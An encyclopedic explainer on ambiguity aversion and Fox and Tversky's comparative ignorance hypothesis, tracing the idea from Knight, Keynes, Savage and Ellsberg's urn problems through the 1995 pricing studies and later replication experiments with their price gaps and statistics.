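# The comparative ignorance hypothesis: when ambiguity aversion appears

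## What is ambiguity aversion, and why is it a puzzle?

The comparative ignorance hypothesis is a proposal in the psychology of decision making that people shy away from bets whose odds they do not know when they compare such a bet with one whose odds are clearer, or compare themselves with someone who knows more. Craig Fox and Amos Tversky proposed it in *Ambiguity Aversion and Comparative Ignorance* (1995).

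Ambiguity aversion is a preference for betting on known probabilities rather than ambiguous ones, whichever outcome wins. Decision theorists use "ambiguity" for uncertainty in which the probabilities are unknown or only vaguely known, and usually call it "risk" when people know them. Someone who avoids betting on red from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls may simply think it holds few red ones, but that belief can't explain why they would also avoid betting on black. Ambiguity aversion is a puzzle because it is inconsistent with the standard theory of rational choice, even though it looks like ordinary caution and most people recognise it in themselves.

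### Risk, uncertainty and the weight of evidence

Two books published in 1921 raised the underlying issue. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the American economist Frank Knight asked why businesses earn profits when competition should push prices down to costs. He traced the answer to a confusion in the word "risk", which covered both hazards that people can measure and hazards that they cannot. A champagne maker loses a steady share of bottles to bursting, so the loss becomes a regular cost that the customer pays. Insurance likewise turns the hazard of fire into a regular cost. Knight kept the word "risk" for such cases. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory cannot measure the hazard in this way, because the situation is too unusual for anyone to collect similar cases and count how many turned out well. Knight called this "uncertainty" and argued that profit is the income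 of those who bear it.

Knight's view of individual choices is harder to pin down. Knight insisted that the manufacturer makes two judgements, an estimate of the outcome and an estimate of how far to trust the first, and acts on both. But Knight also held that in a single isolated case the difference between risk and uncertainty does not affect conduct. In Knight's example, a man who must bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn, knowing only that it holds red and black balls, has to act as if the chances were equal, but this turned out to be a poor prediction of how people behave.

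In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the English economist John Maynard Keynes approached the problem through logic. He distinguished the probability of a conclusion, which reflects the balance of evidence for and against it, from the "weight" of the argument, which reflects the total amount of relevant evidence. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. Keynes also used urns as an example. One holds equal numbers of black and white balls, and the other holds them in unknown proportion, with each ball as likely to be black as white. The probability of drawing white is one half for both urns, but it rests on more evidence for the first.

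Keynes found it perplexing whether weight should affect people's choices. Early in the book he doubted that it had much practical significance. About two hundred pages later he saw a good case for preferring, other things equal, the action whose results we know most about, but he could find no principle for calculating how much that preference should count.

### What Savage's theory requires

The philosopher Frank Ramsey and later the statistician Leonard Savage proposed inferring people's beliefs from their bets, which seemed to make these worries irrelevant. On this view, someone who would rather stake a prize on England batting first than on Australia batting first thinks England is more likely to bat first, whether that belief rests on a century of records or on a hunch. Fox, Goedde-Menke and Tannenbaum (2021) note in *Ambiguity Aversion and Epistemic Uncertainty* that Savage accepted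 that personal probabilities can be vague but gave the vagueness no role in choice.

The resulting theory, subjective expected utility, has a simple form. A rational person has one set of probabilities over the possible states of the world and a utility for each outcome. The value of an act is the utility of its outcome in each state, multiplied by the probability of that state and added up:

value of act = *p*₁ × *u*₁ + *p*₂ × *u*₂ + … , where the *p*'s sum to 1.

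The person picks the act with the highest value. Savage derived this formula from postulates about preferences, two of which matter most here. The first is that a person can rank all the available acts consistently. The second, which Savage named the sure-thing principle, is that if two acts pay the same amount when some event happens, the size of that shared payment must not affect the choice between them. Its rationale is that a payment you would receive either way gives no reason to favour either act.

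If a person's choices obey all the postulates, an observer can infer the person's probabilities from those choices. Much or all of the uncertainty that Knight called unmeasurable could then be measured. Researchers can check whether people do obey the postulates, and whether they want to.

### Ellsberg's two urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at the RAND Corporation, asked readers to imagine two urns, each holding 100 balls. The known urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black. The unknown urn also contains only red and black balls, but the reader has no information about the proportion, so anywhere from 0 to 100 could be red. The reader bets on the color of a ball drawn at random from one of the urns, winning $100 if correct and nothing if wrong.

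Ellsberg then asked four questions about which bets people preferred. Most people did not care whether they bet on red or black from the unknown urn, or on red or black from the known urn. But when asked to choose between the urns, most preferred the known urn both for a bet on red and for a bet on black.

Suppose now that such a person has a single set of probabilities, as Savage's theory requires. Call the probability of red *k* for the known urn and *m* for the unknown urn. Every ball is red or black, so the probabilities of black are 1 − *k* and 1 − *m*. All four bets have the same prize and the same consolation of nothing, which means that the better bet is always the one with the higher probability of winning. The two preferences therefore translate as follows:

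- Known urn preferred for red: *k* > *m*.
- Known urn preferred for black: 1 − *k* > 1 − *m*, which is the same as *k* < *m*.

No pair of probabilities satisfies both inequalities. With *k* at one half, the first choice implies that the chance of red in the unknown urn is below 50%, and the second implies that the chance of black there is also below 50%, but the two chances must sum to 100%. The minority who prefer the unknown urn both times are also inconsistent, because their choices imply that both chances are above 50%.

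Risk aversion cannot explain the pattern, because every bet offers the same two outcomes and so the derivation does not depend on the shape of the utility function. A fixed suspicion about the unknown urn cannot explain it either, because a person who thinks the experimenter has put in too few red balls should be glad to bet on black.

A second example from Ellsberg shows which postulate people violate. A single urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. People choose first between the top two bets below, then between the bottom two.

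| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| On red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| On black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| On red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| On black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People very often choose red over black, and then black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow. Within each pair, the yellow column is constant, at $0 in the first and $100 in the second. Under the sure-thing principle, a constant column should not affect the choice, and without it the two pairs are identical. Someone who chooses red should therefore also choose red-or-yellow. People who switch do have a reason, because they are choosing the bets whose odds they know. Red wins on 30 of the 90 balls and black-or-yellow wins on 60, but the number of winning balls is unknown for the other two bets.

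Ellsberg's own evidence was informal. He had put the questions to colleagues and others under what he called "absolutely nonexperimental conditions", and he cited one nearly identical experiment, by the economist John Chipman, with similar results. Later experiments have easily reproduced the basic pattern, and Fox and colleagues cite several reviews of them.

### Mistake or considered choice?

A defender of Savage can reply that people make mistakes in betting, as they do in arithmetic, and correct them when someone points them out. Ellsberg tried pointing them out. Some of the people he questioned, including the economists Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson, followed the axioms or said that they would. Others broke them cheerfully. Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, was inclined to make choices the axioms forbid, but felt guilty about it and went back to further analysis. Ellsberg was impressed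 that a number of people he considered "not only sophisticated but reasonable", including Savage when Ellsberg last asked him, thought the matter through, saw the conflict and decided to keep their choices.

Ellsberg concluded that these people were responding to something the theory leaves out. The theory considers how desirable the outcomes are and how likely they seem, but not the quality of the information behind those likelihoods, which includes how much there is, how reliable it is, and whether the sources agree. He called this third factor ambiguity. It is close to Keynes's weight, but differs because a large body of evidence can still be ambiguous if it conflicts. Many people still chose the known urn for a bet on red even when Ellsberg cut its red balls from 50 to 49, giving up a little probability to avoid the ambiguity. When he let them see a small sample from the unknown urn,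 such as two red balls and two black, they became less reluctant to bet on it, but some reluctance remained.

Ellsberg also described the argument between the two sides. The follower of Savage objects that the cautious person counts the bad possibilities twice, since a best estimate already gives them their proper weight. The cautious person replies that the best estimate is itself in doubt. It is good enough for small bets, but when the stakes are serious, it seems sensible to ask how badly things could go if the estimate is wrong, and to favour acts that do tolerably well across the range of reasonable estimates.

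Raiffa objected that people who can choose their own colour can toss a coin to decide between red and black. Whatever the unknown urn contains, their chance of winning is then ½ × *m* + ½ × (1 − *m*), which is one half, the same as for the known urn. Ellsberg acknowledged that this option might change people's choices, but his questions fixed the colour in advance, so people could not use a coin to remove the ambiguity.

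He claimed that people who avoid ambiguity do so deliberately, that they keep to their choices after reflection, and that nobody had yet shown those choices to be foolish. He included himself among these people, but he did not claim to have shown that ambiguity aversion is rational.

### Judging a bet by its worst case

Such people may be using several sets of probabilities instead of one. The best-known formal account of this idea is maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989. The decision maker calculates each bet's expected utility under every set of probabilities that seems possible, values the bet at the lowest result, and picks the bet with the highest value.

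Suppose someone thinks the chance of drawing red from the unknown urn is between 0.3 and 0.7, and values each bet by its worst case. Suppose also, for simplicity, that utility is linear in money, so an even chance of $100 is worth $50. A bet on red is worth $30, because the chance of red could be as low as 0.3. A bet on black is also worth $30, because the chance of red could be as high as 0.7, which leaves 0.3 for black. A bet on either colour from the known urn is worth $50, so the person prefers the known urn for both colours. Ellsberg's contradiction does not arise, because the two bets on the unknown urn are valued using different probabilities of red.

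Under pure worst-case reasoning, a person who could not rule out an urn with no red balls, or one with no black balls, would value a bet on either color at nothing. Ellsberg's own rule, which predates maxmin by almost thirty years, is less extreme. It takes a weighted average of the best estimate and the worst case, with more weight on the best estimate as confidence in it grows. With a best estimate of $50 and a worst case of $30, a person who puts a quarter of the weight on the best estimate values the vague bet at $35. If further evidence raises that weight to three quarters, the value rises to $45, even if the range of possible probabilities stays the same.

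Both rules compute the value of a bet from its own payoffs and the person's beliefs about the urn, without reference to the other bets on offer. On the maxmin figures, the vague bet is worth $30 whether the person is looking at both urns or has never heard of the known urn. One could avoid this implication by assuming that the range of probabilities widens when a clearer bet comes into view, but the usual statement of the theory does not include that assumption, and one would still have to explain why seeing a second urn should change anyone's beliefs about the first.

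Ellsberg's questions could not test this, because the two relevant ones asked the same person about both urns. To test it, an experimenter has to show some people only the clear bet and others only the vague one, and ask each group what its bet is worth. Savage's theory predicts equal prices if people regard red and black as equally likely. Maxmin with the figures above predicts $50 for the clear bet and $30 for the vague one, the same gap as when one person sees both. Fox and Tversky expected a large gap when people see both bets, and little or none when they see only one.

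## What did Fox and Tversky propose and find?

Fox and Tversky's prediction grew out of an earlier result that ambiguity aversion could not explain. Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, found that people often like betting on their own opinions, provided they feel they know the subject. If people disliked vague odds as such, they should dislike these bets, because nobody can work out exact odds for a football match or an election.

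### Betting on what you know

They matched each opinion with a lottery. Someone who gives a team a 70% chance of winning can bet, for the same prize, either on the team or on drawing one of 70 winning chips from a bag of 100. Savage's theory predicts indifference, because the person has just judged the two events equally likely, while ambiguity aversion predicts a preference for the bag.

In one experiment, Heath and Tversky asked 110 psychology students to rate their knowledge of football and politics, and recruited 23 who considered themselves strong in one and weak in the other. These students predicted the winners of 20 football games and 20 state contests in the 1988 presidential election, and estimated the probability that each prediction was right. They then ranked sets of three bets with the same stated chance of winning: a prediction from their strong subject, a prediction from their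 weak subject, and a lottery. The average rank was 1.64 for the strong subject (where 1 is best), 2.12 for the lottery and 2.23 for the weak subject.

Ambiguity aversion could explain why the students preferred the lottery to bets on their weak subject, but not why they preferred bets on their strong subject to the lottery, since their opinions were vague in both subjects. The preference for the lottery over the weak subject was also small. It was clearer in a separate experiment on general knowledge questions, where students who were at most 50% sure of an answer usually preferred the matched lottery to betting on that answer. Those playing for money bet on their own answer only 29% of the time.

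The students preferred to bet on the subject they knew, even though those bets won least often. Their predictions came true 60% of the time in the strong subject and 64% in the weak one, while the matched lotteries would have won 69% of the time. These results rule out the possibility that the students had understated their chances in the subject they knew, which would have made those bets better than the lotteries.

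Heath and Tversky called their explanation the competence hypothesis. When events seem equally likely, people prefer to bet on the ones they feel knowledgeable about. How knowledgeable they feel depends on what they know relative to what could be known. Heath and Tversky thought the main reason for this preference was credit and blame. A football expert can take credit for a win and call a loss an upset, but people attribute a novice's win to luck and a novice's loss to ignorance. A lottery falls between these two cases, because people attribute both winning and losing to luck.

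The same idea applies to Ellsberg's unknown urn, whose contents somebody could know but the bettor does not. It also applies to a preference unrelated to how vague the odds are. Heath and Tversky asked 184 people to choose between betting on whether a randomly chosen share would rise or fall tomorrow and betting on whether it had risen or fallen yesterday, without looking it up. Both bets are equally ambiguous, but 67% chose to bet on tomorrow's movement, which nobody knows yet.

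Tversky and his collaborators came to describe such patterns as source preference, meaning that people prefer to bet on one kind of uncertainty over another, whether they are betting for or against the event. In Heath and Tversky's pricing experiment, Stanford students priced bets that paid $15 if a statement was true. The median price was $7.50 for the statement that more than 85% of Stanford undergraduates get campus housing, and $10 for the opposite statement. For the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, with the threshold at 70%, the two medians were $3 and $7. As with Ellsberg's two colours, no single probability estimate can explain why students priced both Nevada bets lower. Across all twelve pairs of topics, the average price was $7.12 for familiar bets, $5.96 for unfamiliar ones and $7 for a coin toss with the same prize.

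In the football and politics experiment, the students saw all three bets together when they ranked them. In the pricing experiment, each student priced twelve bets on topics that differed in familiarity. Neither experiment could therefore show whether feeling ignorant is enough to lower the value people place on a bet, or whether it does so only when they can compare the bet with something more familiar.

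### The hypothesis and its two claims

Fox and Tversky proposed that the "predominant source of ambiguity aversion" is a contrast between states of knowledge. When people judge an uncertain event in isolation, they try to estimate how likely it is and pay little attention to how good their evidence is. When they compare two events and know more about one than the other, the contrast makes the less familiar bet less attractive, or the more familiar bet more attractive. Fox and Tversky held that comparing oneself with a more knowledgeable person has the same effect.

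Fox and Tversky predicted from this that ambiguity aversion will appear when people evaluate clear and vague bets jointly, but will "greatly diminish or disappear when they evaluate each prospect in isolation" (quoted in Arlo-Costa and Helzner, 2005, *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Phenomenon*). The claim that it will disappear is stronger than the claim that it will greatly diminish. Both concern the price gap, the average price people give the clear bet minus the average price they give the vague one.

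- **The weaker claim** is that the price gap shrinks when people judge each bet alone. This leaves room for some dislike of ambiguity that needs no comparison.
- **The stronger claim** is that the price gap disappears. People who see only one bet would then price it much as Savage's theory describes, and ambiguity aversion would be entirely a product of comparison.

The stronger claim is hard to test because an experimenter controls which bets people see but not what they think about. Fox and Tversky pointed out that someone who sees only the unknown urn may still think of a 50–50 urn, especially if they have met Ellsberg's problem before, and that someone who sees both urns may not compare them. A price gap between bets evaluated in isolation therefore does not refute the hypothesis outright, since a defender can attribute it to comparisons that people made privately. The weaker claim is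 less vulnerable to this problem because it requires only that showing people both bets makes them more likely to compare.

### Study 1: two bags of poker chips

Fox and Tversky's first study adapted Ellsberg's two-urn problem by asking people to price the bets. They divided 141 Stanford undergraduates into three groups. One group priced a bet on a bag with 50 red and 50 black poker chips, another priced a bet on a bag of 100 red and black chips in unknown proportion, and the third priced both. The students stated the most they would pay for a ticket worth $100 if a chip drawn at random matched their chosen colour, and nothing otherwise. Dolan and Jones (2002) explain in *Explaining attitudes towards ambiguity* that the students chose a colour before pricing the bet and that the prize was hypothetical.

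The student chooses which colour to bet on. If *m* is the student's probability of red, betting on the likelier colour gives a chance of winning equal to the larger of *m* and 1 − *m*, which is at least one half. Savage's theory therefore predicts that the student will value the vague bet at least as much as the clear one, whether or not the other bag is in view.

The students who saw both bags priced the clear bet at $24.34 on average and the vague bet at $14.85. Those who saw only one bag gave $17.94 for the clear bet and $18.42 for the vague one. The price gaps are:

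- Judged together: $24.34 − $14.85 = $9.49
- Judged alone: $17.94 − $18.42 = −$0.48

The gap did not merely shrink in isolation. It reversed slightly, though the reversal is too small to mean anything.

Comparing the two bets raised the price of the clear bet by $6.40, from $17.94 to $24.34, and lowered the price of the vague bet by $3.57, from $18.42 to $14.85. Nearly two thirds of the total change came from the clear bet. "Ambiguity aversion" is a slightly misleading name for this, because the students who saw both bags were drawn to the known odds more than they were put off by the unknown ones.

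These results support the weaker claim well, since the gap fell by almost $10 on bets that people valued at around $18. The stronger claim depends on a gap of zero, which a small study cannot establish. Franco (2007), in *Risk, ambiguity and quantum decision theory*, gives a standard error of $2.50 for the price of the clear bet judged alone. If the prices of the vague bet were about equally variable, the usual 95% range for the gap when each bet is judged alone runs from roughly $7 in favour of the vague bet to $6 in favour of the clear one. The study could therefore have missed a moderate aversion to ambiguity.

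### Study 2: real money

Participants lose nothing by misstating a hypothetical price, so Fox and Tversky repeated the experiment with real incentives. They used urns holding two ping-pong balls and a prize of $20, and asked people for the lowest sum they would accept in place of the bet. To encourage honest answers, they used a variant of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure. In its basic form, the experimenter draws a cash offer at random after the participant has named a price. If the offer is at least as high as the price, the participant takes the cash; otherwise the participant plays the bet. Participants who name too high a price might miss an offer they would have liked, and those who name too low a price might give up the bet for less than it is worth to them.

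The prices, which Franco sets beside those from Study 1, show the same pattern on a smaller scale.

| Study | Condition | Clear bet | Vague bet | Price gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: $100 prize, buying price | Together | $24.34 | $14.85 | $9.49 |
| 1: $100 prize, buying price | Alone | $17.94 | $18.42 | −$0.48 |
| 2: $20 prize, selling price | Together | $9.74 | $8.53 | $1.21 |
| 2: $20 prize, selling price | Alone | $7.58 | $8.04 | −$0.46 |

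People usually ask more to give up a bet than they would pay to acquire it, which probably explains why the prices in Study 2 were much closer to the bet's expected value of $10. When people judged the two bets together, the gap between the prices was 12% of expected value, compared with 19% in Study 1.

In Study 2, the price of the vague bet was $0.49 higher when people saw both bets, and the price of the clear bet was $2.16 higher, so the whole gap came from the clear bet gaining more. Arlo-Costa and Helzner note that the hypothesis does not directly predict this uneven increase. The result is compatible with the hypothesis, which allows comparison to affect either bet, but it fits poorly with the idea that comparison mainly makes people feel ignorant.

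### Study 3: Ellsberg's three colours

For the third study Fox and Tversky adapted Ellsberg's single-urn problem. They described a bag of 30 balls, of which ten were white and the other twenty were red or blue in unknown proportion, and offered a $50 prize on each of four bets:

| Bet | Winning balls (of 30) | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| White | 10 | Clear |
| Red or blue | 20 | Clear |
| Red | 0 to 20 | Vague |
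| White or blue | 10 to 30 | Vague |

One group priced all four bets. Of the other two groups, one priced only the clear pair and one only the vague pair.

The bets come in pairs so that guesses about the mixture largely cancel out when the two prices are added. Each pair covers every ball in the bag exactly once, so someone who thinks only five balls are red will put a low price on red but should put a correspondingly high price on white or blue, which would win on the other 25. If people still price the clear pair higher in total than the vague pair, the difference reflects a dislike of the vagueness rather than a hunch about the colours.

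Fox and Tversky expected some ambiguity aversion in the three-colour problem even among people who priced only the vague bets. Everyone is told that exactly ten balls are white, so these people can compare the vague bets with a known quantity, whereas the unknown bag in Study 1 gave people no clear odds to think about. Fox and Tversky predicted stronger aversion in the group that priced all four bets. Dolan and Jones describe the results as consistent with the hypothesis, particularly for the two bets with the higher chance of winning.

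This reasoning is plausible, but Arló-Costa and Helzner (2010), in *Ambiguity aversion*, object that it breaks the symmetry between Ellsberg's two problems, which they think should have a single explanation. The reasoning also means that Study 3 can support only the weaker claim. If the hypothesis allows a price gap in isolation whenever a bet's description includes some known odds, finding such a gap cannot count against the hypothesis.

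### Studies 4 to 6: real events and better-informed people

Bags and urns are a special case, because one of the bets has exact odds. In the later studies in *Ambiguity Aversion and Comparative Ignorance*, Fox and Tversky used uncertain real-world events, some familiar to the participants and some not. Nobody can calculate the odds of such events, so both bets are vague and differ only in how much the bettor knows. People again favoured the familiar event when they evaluated both, and the preference seemed to vanish when they evaluated only one. The effect can therefore occur when people know more about one event than the other, even if neither has known probabilities.

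Fox and Tversky also tested the social side of the hypothesis by telling some participants that better-informed people were facing the same question. This made them less willing to bet on their own answer. It is perhaps the most telling manipulation of the series, because the event, the prize and the participant's own information all stay the same. As long as the prize depends only on the event, an expert's knowledge is no reason to value the bet differently. In the urn studies, by contrast, a sceptic could say that the second urn gave people a hint about how to think about the first.

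This result had some precedent. Heath and Tversky cite a 1986 experiment by Shawn Curley, Frank Yates and Richard Abrams, in which people avoided the unknown urn more strongly when they expected others to see its contents afterwards. But those people had an audience and so might look foolish. Merely hearing that experts exist makes people aware of what they do not know, even if no expert will ever learn how they bet.

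### What this means for theories of choice

The studies suggest that source preference is comparative, with people discounting an unfamiliar kind of uncertainty only, or at least more, when a more familiar kind is there for contrast. Dolan and Jones report that Fox and Tversky distinguished source preference from source sensitivity, which means that the weights people give to uncertain events do not add up as probabilities do. Many theories use such weights to explain Ellsberg's pattern. Fox and Tversky instead attributed ambiguity aversion to source preference, and so thought it would not be reliably captured by a theory that assigns each event a weight without considering the other options available.

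An economist can estimate the resulting error for maxmin expected utility, which values a bet by its worst plausible probability, by fitting the theory to the students in Study 1 who saw both bags. Assume for simplicity that price is proportional to the chance of winning. These students priced the vague bet at 61% of the clear one ($14.85 ÷ $24.34), so the worst plausible chance of winning must be about 61% of one half, or 0.31. Students who saw only the clear bet priced it at $17.94, so the economist would predict that students who saw only the vague bet would price it at 61% of that, or about $10.95. They actually priced it at $18.42. If researchers fit a theory that ignores context to side-by-side choices, it will exaggerate ambiguity aversion wherever people consider one option at a time.

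Kopylov (2021), in *Multiple priors and comparative ignorance*, keeps the idea that people consider a set of probabilities, but lets the set depend on the available bets, because these determine which events a person has to tell apart. When only the unknown urn is on offer, the person only has to distinguish red from black in that urn. Adding the known urn means considering the colours from both, and the person may use a different set of probabilities for this finer division. In a simple version of the model, the person uses one set of probabilities to compare bets that stay within a threshold level of detail, and another set for all other comparisons.

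Suppose a person who sees only the unknown urn takes the chance of red to be one half, and so values a $100 bet on it at $50. When the known urn is also in view, the person switches to the earlier maxmin range of 0.3 to 0.7 and values the same bet at $30. This reproduces the basic effect but makes the person's choices inconsistent. The person would choose the vague bet over $48 in cash, and would choose $48 in cash over a clear bet with a 45% chance of winning, which is worth $45. But if offered the clear and vague bets together, the person would choose the clear one, because $45 is more than $30. These preferences form a cycle. Kopylov's model violates transitivity, the requirement that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, but it keeps all the other axioms of Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory.

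Giving up transitivity is a serious step for a theory of rational choice, but less so for a description of what people do. The harder problem is that the model fits some of the 1995 results better than others. If the odds for the known urn stay at one half, a wider range of probabilities can lower the price of the vague bet but cannot raise the price of the clear one. Yet in both pricing studies, the price of the clear bet rose more than the price of the vague bet fell. Hearing about better-informed people also doesn't change which bets are available, so it shouldn't change a set of probabilities that depends only on the options.

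## Has the finding held up in later experiments?

Later experiments mostly support the weaker claim, that the price gap shrinks when people judge each bet alone, but give little support to the stronger claim that it disappears. In an early challenge, *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Paradox* (Chow and Sarin, 2001) reported a series of pricing experiments with known and unknown odds. The gap was larger when people priced both bets, as Fox and Tversky had predicted, but it persisted when they priced only one. Dolan and Jones describe one of these experiments, in which participants knew only about the bet in front of them and still showed significant ambiguity aversion.

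### What a missing gap can show

A small gap between the prices of the two bets is hard to distinguish from no gap when separate groups price them. When one person prices both bets, that person's general taste for gambling affects both prices and largely cancels out in the difference. This doesn't happen with separate groups, so a few keen gamblers in one group can hide a real gap or create a false one.

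This is why Fox and Tversky's first study could have missed a moderate gap in isolation. Ferreira and Resende (2011), in *Escolhas e Ambiguidades*, reprint its group sizes with what appear to be the standard errors of both prices: $2.50 for the 35 students who saw only the clear bet, and $2.87 for the 39 who saw only the vague one. Combining the two gives a more exact upper end for the 95% range:

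largest plausible gap = −$0.48 + 1.96 × √(2.50² + 2.87²) ≈ $6.98

A gap of that size would be 39% of what students paid for the clear bet alone. Students who saw both bags also priced the vague bet 39% below the clear one. Because prices varied so much, researchers would need about 470 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a $3 gap.

To test the weaker claim, researchers have to check whether the gap changes from one condition to the other, which statisticians call an interaction. Finding a significant gap in only one condition is not enough, because the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance. In Fox and Tversky's first study, the gap changed by $9.97. Treating all four average prices as independent gives a standard error of about $4.75, so the change is 2.1 standard errors, just past the usual threshold of 1.96. This calculation is probably too cautious,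 since people who pay a lot for one bet tend to pay a lot for the other.

### Gaps that survive isolation

Dolan and Jones tested the hypothesis at eight levels of probability, with 93 students at the University of Newcastle. Each bet paid £10 if a ball drawn from a bag of 100 was blue. Students knew the exact number of blue balls for the clear bets, but only a range centred on that number for the vague bets. One group priced both kinds of bet side by side, and two other groups priced one kind each. Every student then played one bet for real, under the same type of pricing procedure as Fox and Tversky's second study. The table shows the gap between the median prices.

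| Blue balls, clear bet | Blue balls, vague bet | Gap when priced together | Gap when priced alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 90–100 | £0.00 | £1.00 |
| 90 | 80–100 | £0.50 | £2.00 |
| 80 | 60–100 | £2.00 | £2.20 |
| 60 | 40–80 | £1.00 | £1.50 |
| 40 | 20–60 | £1.00 | £1.30 |
| 20 | 0–40 | £0.40 | £0.00 |
| 10 | 0–20 | −£0.20 | −£0.25 |
| 5 | 0–10 | £0.00 | −£0.05 |

The gap in isolation was statistically significant at four levels, from 40 to 90 blue balls, which contradicts the stronger claim. Dolan and Jones found no support for the weaker claim either, because the interaction was not significant at any level. With only about 30 students per group, they could have missed a moderate interaction, but at middling and high probabilities the differences were in the opposite direction from what Fox and Tversky predicted.

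A defender of the hypothesis could object to the design. The vague bets had partly known odds, and Fox and Tversky expected some ambiguity aversion in that situation even without a second bet. Students in the vague-only group also priced eight bets in a row, with ranges from 10 to 40 balls wide, so they could compare vaguer bets with less vague ones.

A more serious problem is that blue was always the winning colour. A student who suspected the experimenters of putting in few blue balls had good reason to price every vague bet low, even without disliking ambiguity. Dolan and Jones also added up the prices of complementary bets, such as those centred on 60 and 40 blue balls. Adding prices cancelled out hunches about the colours in Fox and Tversky's three-colour study, but it doesn't here, because blue wins both bets and the suspicion lowers both prices.

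In their own explanation, Dolan and Jones noted that the hypothesis seemed to hold when people who priced only one kind of bet knew that the other kind existed, and to fail when they didn't. This pattern would be odd for a theory about awareness of one's own ignorance, and it fits poorly with Fox and Tversky's first study, where students who saw only one bag showed no gap.

Arlo-Costa and Helzner found much larger gaps when students priced one bet in isolation. They asked 97 students in an introductory philosophy course how much they would pay for a hypothetical ticket worth $55 if a chip drawn from a bag was black. Two groups were asked about the clear bet and two about the vague one. This was the first question, so nobody had yet read about the other bet. In one pair of groups, the average price was $15.33 for the clear bet and $5.42 for the vague one. In the other pair, which had a slightly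 shorter questionnaire, the averages were $13.65 and $6.40. The gaps remained above $7 when Arlo-Costa and Helzner left out everyone who had given inconsistent answers.

In later questions, chance decided which bag the chip would come from. Students who began with the vague bag paid more as the clear bag became more likely, and students who began with the clear bag paid less as the vague one became more likely. Arlo-Costa and Helzner concluded that people respond to vagueness itself, much as Ellsberg had thought. But the evidence against the comparative ignorance hypothesis comes from the first question. The later questions mention both bags, so the hypothesis also predicts that vagueness will matter there.

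That evidence has two weaknesses. Arlo-Costa and Helzner assigned whole classes to each group, so differences between classes could have affected the prices, although the same pattern appeared in both pairs of groups. Black was also always the winning color, so a low price for the unknown bag could reflect a belief that black was unlikely, which Savage's theory allows. If price is proportional to the chance of winning, a student who put that chance at 18% would have paid about $5.42. Arlo-Costa and Helzner mention a proposal by Dawes, Grankvist and Leland that people avoid Ellsberg's bag because it may be rigged against them. They also had no group that priced the two plain bets side by side, so their results bear only on the stronger claim.

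Arlo Costa and Helzner (2007), in *On the Explanatory Power of Indeterminate Probabilities*, tried a choice in which suspicion of one colour could not explain the result. They told 56 students that the chance of drawing a black ball was between 40% and 60%, and offered three options:

- lose $10 on black, win $12 on white;
- win $11 on black, lose $9 on white;
- receive nothing either way.

The first option has a positive expected value if the chance of black is below about 55%, and the second if it is above 45%. Someone who maximises expected money using a single probability will therefore never choose to receive nothing. But that was the only option that 22 of the 56 students were willing to choose, and the same was true of 12 of the 27 in a second group. A student who distrusted one colour could have bet on the other. However, many people would also refuse an even chance of losing $10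 or winning $12 when they know the odds, because they dislike losses. Receiving nothing is also a certain outcome, so the students had a clear alternative to compare with the bets.

### Adding more bets

Güney and Newell (2019), in *An exploratory investigation of the impact of evaluation context on ambiguity aversion*, let people pick their own colour, which removes the worry that the box was stacked against them. They recruited 354 people online to give buying prices for a hypothetical $100 bet and 363 to give selling prices. The gap was smaller in isolation for both kinds of price, but the *p*-value for the interaction was .051 for buying and .129 for selling. A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference, and researchers usually look for a value below .05. The results lean towards the weaker claim but do not establish it. The test was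 conservative because it did not account for people in the comparative condition having priced both bets, and each group had only about 50 people.

They also showed some people three more boxes alongside the original two. The mix of balls in these boxes was unknown, but the chance of each possible mix was known. In one, for example, the balls were equally likely to be all black or all yellow. Adding these boxes significantly narrowed the price gap between the clear and vague bets by lowering the price of the clear bet. Before exclusions, the clear bet's average buying price was $36.60 when people saw it with only the vague bet, $26.60 when they also saw the three extra boxes, and $25.10 when they saw it alone. The price of the vague bet barely changed.

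People who had more bets to compare showed less ambiguity aversion, which is hard to explain on a simple reading of the hypothesis. Güney and Newell suggest that several extra bets spread people's attention, so the contrast between the clear and vague bets stands out less. Adding just one extra box made no clear difference in their second experiment, which fits this suggestion but does not prove it.

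A third experiment, with 300 people, found the same narrowing in selling prices. With the extra boxes present, people agreed less strongly that information was missing about the vague box (5.18 on a seven-point scale, versus 6.08 without them), but they did not ask significantly more to give up the bet on it, so feeling less ignorant apparently did little to raise its price. The comparison may instead make the clear bet more appealing, by setting a 50–50 box next to one people know nothing about.

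### Familiar and unfamiliar events

In *Ambiguity Aversion, Comparative Ignorance, and Decision Context* (2002), Craig Fox and Martin Weber kept the bet the same and changed what people considered before it. In their first experiment, 110 students at Willamette University in Oregon made a choice about a moderately familiar topic after a choice about either a very familiar topic or an unfamiliar one. Students felt less knowledgeable about the moderately familiar topic, and were less willing to bet on it, when it followed the very familiar topic than when it followed the unfamiliar one.

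Ferreira and Resende repeated this experiment at the University of Brasília and added a version with three topics, collecting 270 questionnaires in all. The bets were about the afternoon temperature on a coming day in Brasília, Belo Horizonte (also in Brazil) and Zagazig, Egypt. For each city, students priced one ticket that paid R$100 if the temperature reached 25°C and another that paid R$100 if it did not. Adding the two prices largely cancels out opinions about the weather, as in the three-colour study.

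Students who had just priced Zagazig valued the Belo Horizonte tickets at R$54.08 in total, compared with R$42.38 for those who had just priced Brasília (*p* = .046). This only just supports the weaker claim. In the version with all three cities, where Belo Horizonte came last, the difference was R$8.17 and not significant.

Ferreira and Resende conclude that their results support the hypothesis, but the answers to their first questions count against the stronger claim that ambiguity aversion appears only with comparison. Students who had not yet seen another city valued the Brasília tickets at R$58.47 and the Zagazig tickets at R$38.79, a highly significant difference. In the three-city version, the gap between these two cities was R$20.57 when each came first and about twice that, R$41.44, when each came second.

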